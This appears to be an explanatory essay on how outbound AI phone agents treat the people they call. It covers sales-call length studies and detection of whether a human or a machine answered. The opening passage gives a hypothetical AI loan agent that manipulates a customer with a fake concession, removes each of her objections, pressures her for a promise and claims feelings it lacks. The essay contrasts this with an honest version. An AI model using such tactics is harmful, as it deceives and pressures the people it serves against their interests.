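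"Now, you qualify for $9,000 over three years," says the agent. Elena says that's far too much for her. "I understand. Let me see, um… I think I can get that down to $3,000 over one year." The lender had planned to sell the one-year loan from the start, so the smaller offer isn't a concession, but the "um" makes it sound like one. Elena now feels she should repay both a favour and a concession.

Elena says she'd have to think about it. The agent replies, "Of course! What's the main thing on your mind?" She says money is tight this month, and the agent answers, "Then your first payment can wait until next month." Elena tries to end the conversation by saying, "Okay, well, thanks for letting me know." The agent replies, "Before you go, can you promise me you'll sign the form tonight? I'd hate to see you miss out." Elena says she'll try.

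Elena has politely refused the smaller loan three times. The agent asked why only so that it could remove her reason, and it ended by expressing a feeling it has no grounds to claim. Nearly all of the agent's moves would fail if it explained them honestly. If it said, "I cancelled your fee so that you'd find it harder to refuse me," Elena would probably end the call.

In the other version, the agent begins, "Hello, this is an AI assistant calling from Northside Loans to ask whether you'd like to renew your loan. It should take about a minute. Is this a bad time?" Elena says she's a bit busy but tells it to go ahead. The French survey experiment found that this kind of question also makes people more likely to agree. It is acceptable here because the agent would have ended the call if she had said it was a bad time.

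"You have one payment left," the agent continues. "A new loan of $3,000 would mean twelve payments of $275, including $300 in interest. If you don't need the money, it's cheaper to finish this loan and stop." Elena says she'd have to think about it. "That's fine. I can send you the terms, or we can leave it there." She says to leave it. "Then I won't call about this again. Thank you for your time. Goodbye."

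The agent speaks for about 40 seconds. It tells Elena the price of the loan and a reason not to take it, and treats "I'd have to think about it" as a probable refusal. This will lose some sales, because a few people who say that do want to think about it. Offering to send the terms lets them decide without anyone waiting on the line, and accept later if they want the loan. If the lender wants to cancel the old late fee, it can do so by letter.

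### What an agent owes for a person's time

A minute of Elena's attention costs the lender about a cent, and she can't get that minute back. In return, an agent should at least say at the start why it is calling. Elena can then decide whether to give it more time, which she can't do while it is asking about her day. In call A, a busy host who hears "I'd like to book a table for four on Saturday" can decide right away whether to deal with it now.

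The agent should also keep the call short, and software can help with this. Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (*Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, 2025) studied 11,627 sales calls by human staff at a European telecoms company. Calls that didn't lead to a sale lasted almost three minutes on average, although a language model could predict failure fairly accurately after one minute. The salespeople seemed to wait for customers to say "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested"), which customers rarely said early in a call. The researchers built a program that uses the conversation so far to determine when the seller should give up. On recorded calls, a version that could stop after 60 or 90 seconds would have cut total calling time by 36% and kept 130 of 132 sales.

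Manzoor and colleagues wanted to free salespeople for the next customer. A company with AI agents has less need of this, but the study weakens one excuse for persistence, because a program can apparently detect many lost sales long before the customer plainly refuses. Almost all the time the program saved came from calls that ended without a sale, which had also taken up the customers' time.

An easy exit means that the agent ends the call when the person says "okay, well" or "I'd better go", without making a final offer or asking for a reason. It also means that the company honors a spoken "please don't call again", even where American rules would let it require people to make that request on a website.

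A person who would prefer a human should be able to get one. This matters most in call C, where hanging up leaves the bill wrong. On an outbound call, waiting on hold would take more of the person's time, so the agent should offer a callback from a human at a time they choose. If no human is available, the agent should say so immediately. In call A, the obvious human is the woman who wants the table, since she can join the call.

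### When the agent mistakes a person for a machine

Before an agent can be polite, it has to work out whether a person has answered. Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva (2026), in *FEND*, checked a random sample of 1,000 outbound AI calls from their employer, Observe.AI. A person answered 48.1% of them, voicemail or an answering machine 44.6%, another AI 6.9%, and an automated phone menu or announcement 0.4%. The AIs that answered were all call screeners, which answer calls from unknown numbers and ask who is calling.

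An agent that mistakes a person for voicemail may talk over them with a recorded-style message and hang up, while one that mistakes them for a phone menu may stay on the line waiting for options. Either would be insulting from a human caller when the person has just said hello.

Older detection software often mistakes people for machines. On a public set of recordings, the detector in Asterisk, a widely used open-source phone system, labelled 65.8% of live people as machines with its standard settings, and 29.8% after the researchers tuned it. The detector is designed for people who answer with a short "Hello?", so it can mistake anyone who says more than a word or two for a recording. A polite greeting such as "Good evening, Rosa's Kitchen, how can I help?" therefore makes a host more likely to get cut off.

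Kumar and colleagues built a better system that treats whoever answers as a person unless it finds evidence of a machine. Separate detectors check for signs such as a voicemail beep, a phrase like "after the tone", or the unusually short gaps between words in synthetic speech. The system takes up to 20 seconds to classify a call. On the half of the company's calls that the researchers had set aside for testing, it labeled 7 of 241 people (2.9%) as machines.

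That is a large improvement, but it would still affect many people at scale. In a million calls with the same mix of answers:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.481 \times \frac{7}{241} \approx 14{,}000$$

Because the estimate is based on only seven errors, the true figure could plausibly be from about 7,000 to 28,000. The calls also came from one company's campaign, so another company's rate could be quite different.

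Kumar and colleagues say that people with accents or poor phone lines are among the most likely to suffer from these mistakes, but their data couldn't show how error rates vary between groups. A detector that looks for the timing of synthetic speech might be especially likely to misjudge someone like Kadeem, who speaks through a speech-generating device. The researchers would want error rates measured for each group before companies treat callers differently on a large scale.

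They also reject the idea that detection can replace disclosure, because relying on it could make it seem normal for machines not to identify themselves. Their choice to assume a human by default also makes sense because, as they put it, "talk time is cheap". An agent that greets a voicemail system politely wastes a few seconds of its own time and a fraction of a cent. When it isn't sure who has answered, it can say hello again and wait.
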